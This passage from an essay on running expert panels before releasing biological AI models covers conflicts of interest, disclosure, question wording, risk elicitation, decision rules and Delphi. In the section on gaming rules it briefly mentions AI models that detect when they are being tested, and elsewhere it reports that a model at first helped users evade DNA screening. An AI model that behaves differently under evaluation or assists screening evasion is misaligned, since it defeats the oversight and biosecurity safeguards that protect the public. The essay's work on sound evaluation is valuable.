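|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's sponsor | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

The result for sponsors is too uncertain to use, since it is consistent with a considerable effect in either direction. Oddly, people with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to favour the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that any tie to industry may indicate a generally favourable attitude to it. If so, experts made to sell their shares would still have that attitude, even though the conflict of interest was gone.

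Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed any result. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the agency's supporters saw this as proof that its conflict rules worked. Lurie and colleagues still wanted the FDA to exclude people with large interests.

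A much bigger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting for the sponsor were 1.49 times as high for members with ties only to the sponsor as for members without ties. For members who also had ties to the sponsor's competitors, the ratio was 1.16, which could easily be chance. For members who served on advisory boards for the sponsor alone, it was 4.97. The New York Times reports that members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63% for those tied only to the sponsor and 84% for those on its advisory boards alone.

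*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) reports that members who owned shares only in the sponsor, or were its paid speakers, were more likely to vote in its favour. Members who had taken honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members without ties.

An expert who works for every firm in an industry may have little reason to favour one of them. But a company may also choose advisory board members who already admire its drug, in which case the seat didn't cause their enthusiasm. Voting records can't show which explanation is right. Either way, the tie suggests that an expert may favour the company, so organisers should worry more about a seat on the developer's own advisory board than about consulting work for several AI companies.

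Ties to several companies may be less reassuring in AI than in medicine, though. Rival drugmakers usually lose sales when the FDA approves a drug, but a panel that endorses the open release of one biological model may make it easier for every developer to release the next.

The size of the effect also depends on how many members have conflicts. On average, 13% of the participants in the meetings Pham-Kanter studied had a reported interest. Even if each of them was 11 percentage points more likely to vote for the sponsor, the expected share of favourable votes would rise by only 0.13 × 11, or about 1.4 points. This may be why Lurie and colleagues found no reversals. If the same effects held in AI, a developer that filled a panel with its own collaborators would raise the expected share by the full 11 points, and one that used its advisory board might raise it by 32.

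Results also depend on the definition of a conflict. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), which also analysed votes on the FDA's drug committees, found that, under the agency's narrow measure, conflicted members had a weak tendency to favour approval. Under a broader measure of ties to drug companies, conflicted members were significantly less likely to favour approval. The paper found stronger evidence that members' characteristics, such as their expertise, affected their votes.

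People who appear to represent the public can also bring industry ties to a committee. Lurie and colleagues counted 771 speakers in the public part of the meetings, and at least 37% had a conflict. In 47 cases, a sponsor had flown the speaker in. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to such ties among the patient and consumer representatives on its committees than among its scientists. An AI developer that invites a patient group to speak about benefits should ask who funds the group.

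### Whether disclosure makes advice better or worse

Disclosure takes little effort and excludes nobody, but it can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) demonstrated this in an experiment with jars of coins, which Cain describes in detail in a doctoral dissertation. The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value of the coins. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses.

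In one group, the advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate. In the other two groups, the advisers earned more when the estimators guessed too high, and the estimators in only one of these groups received a note saying so. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
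| Estimators' average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. It raised their advice by $4, but estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more than those who didn't know. Their average guess was almost exactly right by luck, because students generally undervalued the jars, but their individual guesses were further from the truth.

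The researchers offer two explanations. Advisers may feel entitled to exaggerate once they have warned the listener, an effect the researchers call moral licensing. Advisers may also exaggerate strategically because they expect the listener to discount what they say.

Warnings may also fail because people can't ignore a number they have seen. In another experiment from Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested figure 50% too high or too low. Some received a warning that the person who suggested the figure wanted a high answer, or a low one. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

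In later experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect or when the people they advised could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020) review these experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* They argue that many of the advisers gave answers they knew to be false, so disclosure helped to expose obvious lies, but most conflicted experts sincerely believe their own advice. This objection seems especially strong for pre-release consultations, because nobody can prove that an expert who put the risk of misuse at 1% was lying.

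Sah repeated a version of the experiment in which people estimated house prices, and advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflicts of interest. The evidence that disclosure harmed the people they advised was weaker, although those people did earn less with disclosure when Sah combined the results with those of the original study.

In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosing conflicts typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, whose norms often put clients first. Scientists on a panel are probably more like these professionals than like students guessing at coins. But a doctor knows who the patient is, whereas a panellist might think of the client as the developer, her own field or the public. A developer that wants disclosure to reduce bias should therefore tell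 panellists whose interests they are there to serve.

Disclosure also works better when people can avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) used a task in which advisers knew how many dots on a grid were filled, and the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, their advice was too high by 29 dots on average without disclosure and by 92 with it. In the next experiment, advisers could choose a payment that rewarded accuracy instead. Without disclosure, 63% took the conflicted payment, compared with 33% of those who knew they would have to disclose it. The proportion of accurate estimates rose from 14% without disclosure to 35% with it.

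Developers can apply this result by telling candidates at the first contact that the final report will list every tie, and by offering a plain fee as an alternative to early access or shares. Some candidates will then choose to have nothing to declare, which they can't do if the disclosure form arrives after they have joined.

None of these experiments involved a panel, but they are a reason not to rely on disclosure to correct the advice. Disclosure still lets the organisers and the public learn that six of ten members work with the developer, which they have no other way to discover.

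### Whether to exclude conflicted experts

The argument for excluding people with conflicts of interest assumes that interests can change judgments. The FDA records support this reasonably well for people whose only ties are to the sponsor, though they can't show that the ties caused the votes.

The argument also depends on nobody being able to correct for the change. Experts are poor judges of their own bias. In a survey described by The New York Times, only 5% of radiation oncologists thought that gifts might affect them, while a third thought gifts would affect their colleagues. The coin experiment showed that people who receive advice do not correct for the bias well either. If both groups fail, the simplest remedy is to take advice from someone else.

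That remedy requires someone else with enough expertise. IAP, an international network of science academies, warns that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that could look like conflicts. This is true of protein design. The Institute for Protein Design develops leading protein-design software. According to its *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, former executive director Lynda Stuart co-chaired the National Academies' 2025 study of AI and biosecurity. It would be hard to assemble a knowledgeable committee that excluded everyone who had ever worked for such an organisation.

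Seven of the 16 FDA committees that Lurie and colleagues studied kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, so organisers can often find experts without conflicts if they try. But one FDA committee assessed a diabetes drug's effects on the heart without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict.

Excluding conflicted experts helps only if their replacements give better advice. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* examined a law that effectively excluded members with conflicts from the FDA's committees. Average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval increased, an unintended result. More approvals do not necessarily mean worse decisions, but a developer that excludes conflicted experts to make its panel more cautious might end up with a less cautious one.

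So a blanket ban on ties to industry would be hard to defend for scientific AI. It is easier to justify excluding only people who hold shares in the developer, advise it exclusively or helped build the model. There are few such people, the evidence is strongest against exclusive ties, and the panel can still ask them what they know.

### Rules that combine exclusion, disclosure, balance and testimony

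Scientific bodies usually combine several ways of handling conflicts of interest. A federal rule, reproduced in the US Office of Research Integrity's *Introduction to RCR*, requires the US National Academies to do their best to exclude anyone with a relevant conflict. They may appoint such a person only if the conflict is unavoidable and they disclose it promptly and publicly. They must also publish the names and short biographies of proposed members and let the public comment, normally before making the appointments. A developer could easily do the same, and outsiders often know about ties that a candidate has forgotten. The developer would need another arrangement for security specialists who can't be named.

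The Academies handle opinions through balance. Their 2003 policy allowed a committee to include people with opposing leanings as long as nobody served as the representative of an interest. Balance suits opinions better than financial interests, because members can debate a subject such as openness, but debate doesn't remove a financial stake such as shares. To balance a panel, organisers also need to know which leanings exist.

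The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets rules for the boards that oversee the Academies' own work. A member with a financial conflict can't take part in the decision it concerns. The policy exempts investments below $15,000 but sets no minimum for income. Members must tell the rest of the board about other relevant ties, including articles in which they took a position on the question, and may then take part fully. Under the same rule, a panel on the protein model would learn that one member had signed a petition for open code and another had called for a ban.

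The World Health Organization asks its experts to declare their interests, then either lets them take part fully and publishes the interest, excludes them from part of the work, or excludes them altogether. These options suit a consultation with several questions. For example, a scientist who sells a competing model could help to assess laboratory risks but leave the room when the panel discusses access.

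The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is stricter about money. Its 2017 independence policy bars panel members from investing in companies that EFSA's work affects, and generally requires a two-year gap after relevant work for such companies. It also limits private money to 25% of the research budget a member controls. EFSA can still invite a conflicted specialist as a "hearing expert", who answers questions but doesn't take part in drafting or deciding. NICE has a similar rule for invited experts.

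Hearing conflicted experts as witnesses is probably the best general arrangement for biological AI models, because it keeps most of their knowledge without giving them a vote. They can still influence the panel, however. If a witness says that retraining the model would take a year, the panel will start from that estimate, and the experiment with population figures suggests that a warning about the witness's interests won't undo the estimate's effect. The panel should also ask a second witness with a different interest, preferably before it hears the first one's estimate.

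Some ties will remain whatever rule the developer adopts. According to Boyd and Bero, the FDA has granted waivers because the interest was too small to matter or because the need for the expert outweighed the conflict. The second reason is easy to abuse, because organisers can always call their favourite expert indispensable. They should have to record whom else they asked.

### Confidentiality, authorship and dissent

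Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment among the purposes of outside testing, partly because it reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Careful recruitment won't achieve this if the developer controls everything the experts say afterwards.

Most consultations need some confidentiality because the model is unreleased, the developer has trade secrets, and some findings could help an attacker. But under a broad confidentiality agreement, the developer can announce that it consulted twenty experts, while an expert who advised against release can't say so publicly. A narrower agreement would name the secret material, such as the weights, unpublished business plans and dangerous sequences, set an end date, and let the experts publish their conclusions and speak to regulators.

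An outside biosecurity specialist should also decide whether a disputed passage is dangerous, because the developer has a reason to call an embarrassing finding hazardous. SecureBio's terms let a developer remove business secrets but not unfavourable results, which shows that companies will accept limits on their control.

Whoever writes the summary has considerable power over what the public learns. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers might disclose which versions testers used, what they tested, their backgrounds and selected examples that influenced decisions. This is useful, but examples chosen for their influence leave out any advice the developer ignored. DeepMind's accounts of its AlphaFold consultations also leave out any such advice.

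The panel should therefore write its own summary, and the developer should change it only to correct factual errors and remove details they have agreed to keep secret. Members who edit a draft by the developer will probably stay close to it. A panel's own draft can also mislead if a forceful chair writes it or if members settle on wording vague enough for everyone to sign.

Publishing dissent guards against this. The summary can give the number of members who disagreed with each conclusion and briefly state their reasons. Naming the dissenters lets readers check their interests, but anonymity protects a junior scientist whose laboratory depends on the developer's software, and the organisers can still publish her interests in general terms. Reporters may give one dissenter on a panel of twelve as much attention as the other eleven members together, so the numbers should appear next to the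 statement.

Developers can go further and let another organisation run the panel. US federal agencies may not use advice from a National Academies committee that an agency has managed or controlled, and under the Academies' 2003 policy a sponsor's employees ordinarily couldn't be members. A university or national academy could choose an AI developer's panel, hold its records and publish its report. That organisation would still depend on the developer for access to the model, and perhaps for future contracts.

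Companies can also fail to act on independent advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, and that it was often unclear who had the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. In such a company, it may be nobody's job to act on a panel's recommendations.

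A useful rule would require the developer to publish a reply to each recommendation before the release, saying whether it accepts the advice and, if not, why. The developer could still reject everything, but it would have to give its reasons while people could still object, and later panels could check whether it had kept its promises. The panel would have to report early enough to allow this, and the four days between SecureBio's final report on GPT-6.2 Astra and the model's release would rarely be enough. Companies might also react to the rule by asking panels only for advice they would find easy to accept.

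### What the law requires

Current laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, contain a few provisions on outside evaluators but almost nothing on their conflicts of interest.

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework. The code also expects independent outside evaluators to test such models, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. The second reflects the old objection that expertise is scarce, and applies when a developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

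California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though a company could comply by reporting that none did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises little about outside experts can easily comply with that part of its framework. The law's whistleblower protections cover certain employees, so they may not protect a panellist who breaks a confidentiality agreement to warn the public.

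New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has gone further on independence with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. But a yearly audit may fall months before or after a release, so it can't replace a consultation about one model.

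Most specialised biological models fall outside these rules. SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. Its training took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six per parameter per letter, or roughly a fiftieth of the threshold. A university laboratory releasing such a model can choose its own advisers, keep their interests undisclosed and write the summary itself.

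## Writing the questions and fixing in advance what the answers will decide

An independent, balanced panel can still give the answers the developer wants, because the developer usually writes the questions and supplies the evidence.

### How a question can favour release

Suppose the developer of the protein-design model asks twelve experts, "How could this model speed up research in your field?" Even those who fear the model will list benefits, and the developer can truthfully announce that all twelve saw some. Asking only what could go wrong has the opposite effect.

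"Do you see any reason not to release the model in June?" makes release the default. An expert who is unsure, or hasn't finished the reading, may leave the answer blank, and the developer can count that as agreement. "Has the developer shown that release is safe?" makes withholding the default. Listing the release options in random order and asking every expert the same questions about each would be fairer.

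Experts asked "Is the model safe?" may compare it with different things. One may compare the model with having no protein-design tools, and another with the free tools everyone already has, so they could agree on every fact and still give opposite answers. Stating the alternative in the question removes this ambiguity and may also improve accuracy. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier experiments in which people judged probabilities better when the question mentioned both an event and its opposite ("How likely is x rather than not x?").

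Fair wording won't help much if all the evidence comes from the developer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a workshop worried about developers highlighting successes and not failures. A better evidence packet would include the model's failed designs, the best free tool's results on the same tests, a list of tests nobody ran, and a critic's memo as long as the developer's. It could also label the model and the free tool A and B. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) describes an experiment on lung cancer treatments in which people found surgery more attractive relative to radiation when the researchers named the treatments. A famous developer's name might similarly affect how experts read a table of results.

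Researchers differ on how much evidence to give experts. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. They provided background data only when it was public and the question was unclear without it, because such data can pull estimates towards the figures it contains. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give their experts as much context as they can, including incident reports and past frequencies. A developer could get the advantages of both approaches by asking experts for a private estimate before they see the evidence and another afterwards. If the evidence moves nearly everyone towards release, the organisers should check what was left out.

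### Rewriting "Is the risk acceptable?"

This question doesn't specify which harm it means, by when, compared with what, or under which form of release. "Acceptable" also combines a factual question with a value judgement. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting a risk into the number of people who might attempt something, the number of attempts each would make, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt would cause. They estimate each part first without AI and then with it. For the protein model, organisers might ask the following questions.

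| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Benefit | Of 100 academic laboratories that start looking for a protein to bind a new drug target, how many will confirm one in the laboratory within 90 days using this model? How many using the comparison tool? |
| Help to beginners | In a supervised trial with harmless stand-in tasks, what percentage of biology graduates new to protein design will finish within ten days using this model? What percentage using the comparison tool? |
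| Serious misuse | How likely is it that, within 24 months of release, someone causes a serious incident with help from this model that the comparison tool could not have given? |
| Loss of control | If the developer publishes the weights, how likely is it that someone will publish a version without the safeguards within 90 days? |
| Imitation | If the developer withholds the model, how likely is it that someone else will publish an equally good one within 12 months? |

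The comparison tool should be a named version of the best free tool on a stated date. Experts answer the questions on benefit and serious misuse twice, once for open weights and once for managed access. "Serious" needs a definition, and organisers could borrow the threshold in California's SB 53, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Organisers should also say who will decide whether an incident counts as serious.

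Organisers could split the misuse question into much smaller steps. Murray and colleagues find that narrow questions are easier to answer, but warn that a list of specific routes to harm will miss some, and that experts may picture different mechanisms for the same step. Participants in Jackson's workshop thought that many current methods yield only a lower limit on the total risk because they miss some routes. The question in the table therefore covers the whole outcome, whatever the route.

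Questions can go wrong even after careful checking. Agencies that collect reef data had checked Hemming's questions for clarity, but two of the 14 were still ambiguous. On another question, about the density of a coral-eating starfish, one participant cut an estimate from 60 to 0.6 during the discussion, and the answer turned out to be 0.14. Nobody could score a question about stranded turtles because the method of counting them changed during the study. Organisers should test the questions on a few people outside the panel and name a second source for each answer.

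Some answers will never be checked. If the developer chooses managed access, nobody will learn what would have happened with open weights, and secret misuse may go unnoticed under any option. The trial with beginners is useful partly because its result will be known within weeks.

### Separating facts from values

Suppose two experts agree that open weights would raise the chance of a serious incident by one percentage point compared with managed access. They also agree that open weights would let 50 more drug projects finish a year early. The first expert would delay 2,000 projects by a year to prevent one incident, so to her the added risk is equivalent to delaying 0.01 × 2,000, or 20, projects. That is fewer than 50, so she favours open weights. The second would delay 10,000 projects, so to him the same risk is equivalent to delaying 100, and he favours managed access. Anyone who would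 delay more than 5,000 projects to prevent one incident should agree with him. More evidence about proteins won't settle their disagreement, because they differ only in how many delayed projects they would accept to prevent an incident.

Experts can agree on a recommendation but disagree about the reasons for it. Suppose one expert puts the added risk of harm at 5% and would delay 2,000 projects to prevent that harm, while another puts the risk at 0.1% and would delay 100,000. Multiplying the two figures gives 100 projects in each case, which is how many each expert would delay to avoid the risk. Both recommend managed access, but a test showing that the true risk is close to 0.1% would change only the first expert's mind. A developer that recorded only their recommendations would not know this.

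The panel should estimate the facts first, and the organisers should report those estimates separately from any recommendation. Experts may also say what risk they would accept, but the developer could ask patients or the public too. The separation is never perfect, because choosing which harms to ask about is itself a value judgment, as when organisers ask about deaths but not delayed treatments.

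### Asking for a range and a level of confidence

A single number doesn't show how unsure an expert is. In the four-step question, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two. Asked about the trial with beginners, an expert might answer 5%, 30%, 12% and "60% confident".

Experts choose different levels of confidence, so organisers usually convert their ranges to a common level, such as 80%. If an expert gives a best guess of 12% and is 60% confident that the answer lies between 5% and 30%, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60. The lower limit becomes 12 − 7 × 80/60, or about 3%, and the upper becomes 12 + 18 × 80/60, or 36%. The expert then sees the new range and can change it.

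People don't seem able to produce a 90% range when asked for one directly. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found that people gave ranges of about the same width whatever confidence level they were asked for. When people rated their confidence in their own "90%" ranges, it could be 50% or lower, and the ranges contained the true value even less often than that. Experts have the same trouble. In another experiment, information technology professionals gave ranges that were closer to the truth than students' ranges but also narrower, so they were about as overconfident as the students.

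In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested the four-step question in three small studies of epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists. The experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, so they were still overconfident, but substantially less so than in earlier research. In two of the studies, the four-step question appeared to reduce overconfidence more than a three-part version with a fixed level of confidence. The estimated effect was moderate (0.61 standard deviations), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be negligible.

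The order of the steps seems to matter little. Users of the method often ask for the best guess after the limits so that experts don't cling to it. Mandel and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 550 members of the public, half of whom gave the best guess first. The order made no significant difference to the accuracy of the best guesses in eight of nine tests, though the pooled results showed a small advantage for putting it last. The 80% ranges contained the true value only 62% to 67% of the time. Everyone answered all four parts, so the results can't show whether four parts are better than three. About a quarter of the sets of answers in the first two experiments were incomplete or inconsistent, for example with a best guess outside the range, which shows the need for a form that checks the answers.

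Hemming and colleagues asked groups questions about the Great Barrier Reef, with each person giving a range they were 80% sure contained the true answer. The groups' average ranges typically contained the true answer for 69% of the questions at first and 77% after discussion. The study had no control group, so people may have improved simply because they answered twice.

The four-step question is worth using because it takes little effort, but organisers should expect an "80%" range to contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found very little evidence for or against specific choices of this kind. Widening every range by a fixed formula may not solve the problem. A comment on the statistics blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) argues that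 no mathematical correction works consistently.

Organisers also cannot easily tell which panellists give reliable ranges. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, calculate that a sound statistical test needs more than 50 questions with known answers, but most exercises use fewer than 20. Even if an expert's 80% ranges are perfectly reliable, there is only a 30% chance that exactly eight out of ten will contain the true answer.

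### Framing, anchors and probability words

The lung cancer experiment also tested framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different ways. People found surgery more appealing when they saw the chances of living than when they saw the chances of dying. The 424 physicians who took part showed the effect just as patients and students did. *Describing treatment effects to patients. How they are expressed makes a difference*, a review of 40 experiments, found that people were about one and a half times as likely to prefer surgery when they saw survival figures. They also preferred active treatment when they saw relative reductions in risk instead of absolute ones.

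The same choices arise in reporting safety results for AI models. In Microsoft's study, DNA-screening software caught 97% of the potentially dangerous sequences after the company's patches, which means it missed three in every hundred. Similarly, a model that raised a risk from one in a million to two in a million would double it. An enthusiast would probably quote the 97% and the increase of one in a million, while an alarmed expert would probably quote the misses and the doubling.

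Evidence packets should give both versions, since leaving one out is worse, but even this may not be neutral. *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (I.M. Matters, 2011) reports a study in which doctors and patients made the most accurate decisions when they saw survival, mortality and relative reduction together. Yet Mazur and Hickam (1990) found that patients who saw summary figures for both survival and mortality chose as if they had seen only mortality. A developer surveying several hundred experts could also give a random half of them a different wording and report any gap between the two groups' answers.

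Anchoring is people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have already seen. Cain's experiment on population figures showed that warnings barely weaken it, so a question shouldn't include the developer's own estimate, even as an example. People can also anchor on their own first answers. Hemming's participants typically changed only three of their 13 best guesses after discussion, which is a reason to get the wording right before anyone answers. Asking for several estimates is a common way to counter anchoring in people, but *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that it doesn't always reduce bias in language models. Developers who use these models in place of scarce experts should be careful about relying on it.

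Words such as "unlikely" are vague about probability, yet they draw attention either to the chance that something will happen or to the chance that it won't. "There is some chance of misuse" and "misuse is doubtful" could both describe a 20% probability, but the first sounds like a warning and the second like reassurance. Jackson and colleagues say that "meaningful uplift", a phrase from companies' safety policies, correctly identifies a concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to prove wrong. Panellists should give probabilities as numbers and use words to explain their reasons.

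### Prompts that draw out objections

Experts who know a model's weaknesses may not mention them unless someone asks. Organisers can tell the panel, "It is two years after the release, and the release has clearly failed. Write down what happened." This exercise, often called a premortem, lets an enthusiast describe a problem without opposing the release.

The evidence for asking experts to imagine how a new technology could fail is mostly indirect. In an experiment that Mandel and colleagues describe, Herzog and Hertwig asked people to make an estimate, imagine that it was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. The average of their two estimates was more accurate than the average for people who had just answered twice. However, imagining why an estimate is wrong is easier than foreseeing how a new technology will fail.

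A premortem about release prompts the panel to think only about how release could go wrong. People tend to judge events more likely when they come to mind easily, so a vivid story about misuse could inflate later estimates of its likelihood. The panel should therefore also imagine that withholding the model has clearly failed, perhaps because a treatment came years late or a less careful rival took over the field.

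Writing the best case against one's own view has somewhat better support. Hu and Simmons (2022) cite research in which asking people to consider alternatives improved their accuracy, reduced overconfidence and made them less inclined to read evidence as confirming what they already believed. An enthusiast who writes the case for restriction may also tell the organisers about weaknesses that a biosecurity specialist would miss. Some members will write a weak case on purpose, so a member who holds the opposing view should be able to add to it.

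A panel can also appoint a critic, which guarantees objections and protects junior members who would hesitate to raise them. But the other members may dismiss the objections as part of the critic's job, and a critic who doesn't believe them may choose weak ones. Murray and colleagues use a milder version, in which skilled forecasters question the experts about their reasons. If the organisers can recruit a real sceptic with relevant knowledge, that would probably work better than appointing a critic.

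Organisers can also check whether reviewers are reading critically. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert disputed all three. This was only one reviewer, but a developer could use the same test to see whether its panel merely approves the figures it receives, provided the developer corrects the false figures immediately afterwards.

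### Deciding in advance what the answers will mean

A developer should write down what it will do with each possible set of answers before it asks the questions. If it sees the answers first, it can choose a standard that its model meets. For example, if the panel puts the chance of serious misuse at 0.4%, the developer can call this "well under 1%". Aviation has long set limits in advance. Murray and colleagues cite a US rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

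For the protein model, the rule might allow a form of release if it meets three conditions:

- The median best guess for the chance of serious misuse is no more than 0.1%.
- The median upper limit is no more than 1%.
- At least five more laboratories in every hundred would succeed than with the comparison tool.

If open weights meet all three conditions, the developer publishes them. If only managed access does, the developer chooses that. If neither does, the developer delays for six months, runs the tests the panel considers most informative and asks the panel again. The table uses invented figures to show three possible panels, all of which expect a large enough benefit.

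| Chance of serious misuse: best guess (upper limit) | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 0.05% (0.6%) | 0.4% (3%) | 0.08% (4%) |
| Managed access | 0.01% (0.2%) | 0.05% (0.7%) | 0.06% (2%) |
| Decision | Open release | Managed access | Delay |

Panel C's best guesses are low enough for open release, but its members are too unsure, so the developer delays. Under a rule based only on best guesses, it would have published the weights. Overconfident experts give upper estimates that are too low, which makes the developer's rule more favourable to release than it looks, so the developer should choose a stricter limit to compensate. The limits are value judgments, so the developer should explain them and not attribute them to the panel.

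The panel can do much of its work before the model is finished. Murray and colleagues ask experts what would follow if a certain test were the hardest that an AI system could pass, and repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty. The developer could collect such answers early and then use the ones that match the model's actual results, which would help when there are only days between the final tests and the launch. Experts would still need up to a month of part-time work for one of Murray's full risk models.

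Such rules can be too rigid. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra at first helped with requests to evade DNA screening, and a rule about beginners in a trial would not have covered that weakness. Circumstances can also change in the week before a launch. A rule that measures uplift against free tools adapts to some changes, because a rival's equally good model becomes the comparison tool. In other cases, the developer can keep the right to depart from the rule, as long as it publishes its reasons before the release. The panel could also have the right to call a short pause if it finds something the rule doesn't cover.

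People can also game rules. An enthusiast who knows the limit can answer just below it, at 0.09%, and an alarmed expert can answer above it, at 0.2%. The developer can train its model to do well on the chosen test, or pick a comparison tool that makes the uplift look small. Participants in Jackson's workshop also worried about gamed tests and about models that detect when they are being tested. Medians limit the influence of a few strategic answers. An outside organisation could choose the comparison tool, keep some test tasks private, and withhold the rule from the panel until it has answered.

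Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check estimates of catastrophic risk against catastrophes that haven't happened, so a precise limit may rest on poor numbers. But a developer without a rule relies on the same numbers and can interpret them however it likes. If a developer with a rule departs from it at three launches in a row, always in favour of release, outsiders can at least notice.

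## Delphi and other ways to combine private estimates with discussion

Once a developer has its questions and its decision rule, it has to collect the panel's answers. Meetings, the obvious way to do this, distort opinion in fairly predictable ways.

### What goes wrong in an open meeting

Suppose the panel on the protein-design model meets in person, and the chair asks how likely serious misuse is. A famous protein designer answers first and says 0.01%. The next speaker had 1% in mind but now says 0.1%. A junior virologist has good reason to say 5%, but her laboratory depends on the famous designer's software, so she says nothing. The minutes record broad agreement on about 0.1%.

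The first speaker set the range of estimates, the second adjusted to it, and the minutes did not include the minority view. Status and majority opinion also shaped discussion in the groups that Murphy and colleagues reviewed.

People will even converge on a figure that has no basis. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, describes an experiment from the 1930s by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in which people in a completely dark room estimated how far a fixed point of light seemed to drift. People working alone gave quite different distances, but once they heard one another's estimates in groups of two or three, their answers soon came together.

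Meetings have the advantage that a member can ask what a colleague means by "misuse", or point out that an argument rests on an outdated paper. Sackman cites a 1967 review that concluded that groups do better than individuals in some settings and worse in others, and that a lot depends on an experienced, neutral leader.

### How Delphi works

Delphi lets people exchange arguments without meeting. Researchers at RAND developed it in the late 1940s. McKiernan (2007) writes that American military planners wanted closer links between operations and new technology after the Second World War, and that the limits of forecasting from probabilities soon became clear. RAND's early Delphi studies forecast scientific and technological progress. By 1974 companies, governments and universities had published hundreds of Delphi studies, some on subjects as vague as the quality of life.

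A typical Delphi has four steps:

1. Each expert answers the questions alone and gives reasons. Only the facilitator knows who wrote what.
2. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the spread, with the reasons but no names.
3. Each expert reads the summary and answers again in private, with or without changes.
4. The facilitator repeats the feedback and revision until a stopping rule applies, then reports the last set of answers as a statistic, not as a negotiated statement.

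Because the experts never meet, the facilitator has to pass on all the important information, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out. This gives the facilitator a lot of power. A facilitator who works for the developer could shorten a sceptic's argument and quote an enthusiast's in full, and none of the experts would know.

If the organisers keep running rounds until the experts agree, the last dissenters have a reason to give in. Sackman suspected that many gave in to spare everyone another tedious round. A better rule is to stop when the answers stop changing, whether or not the experts agree, or after a number of rounds announced at the start. Most studies gained little after the third or fourth round, and one Delphi specialist whom Sackman quotes thought two were often enough.

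### The IDEA protocol

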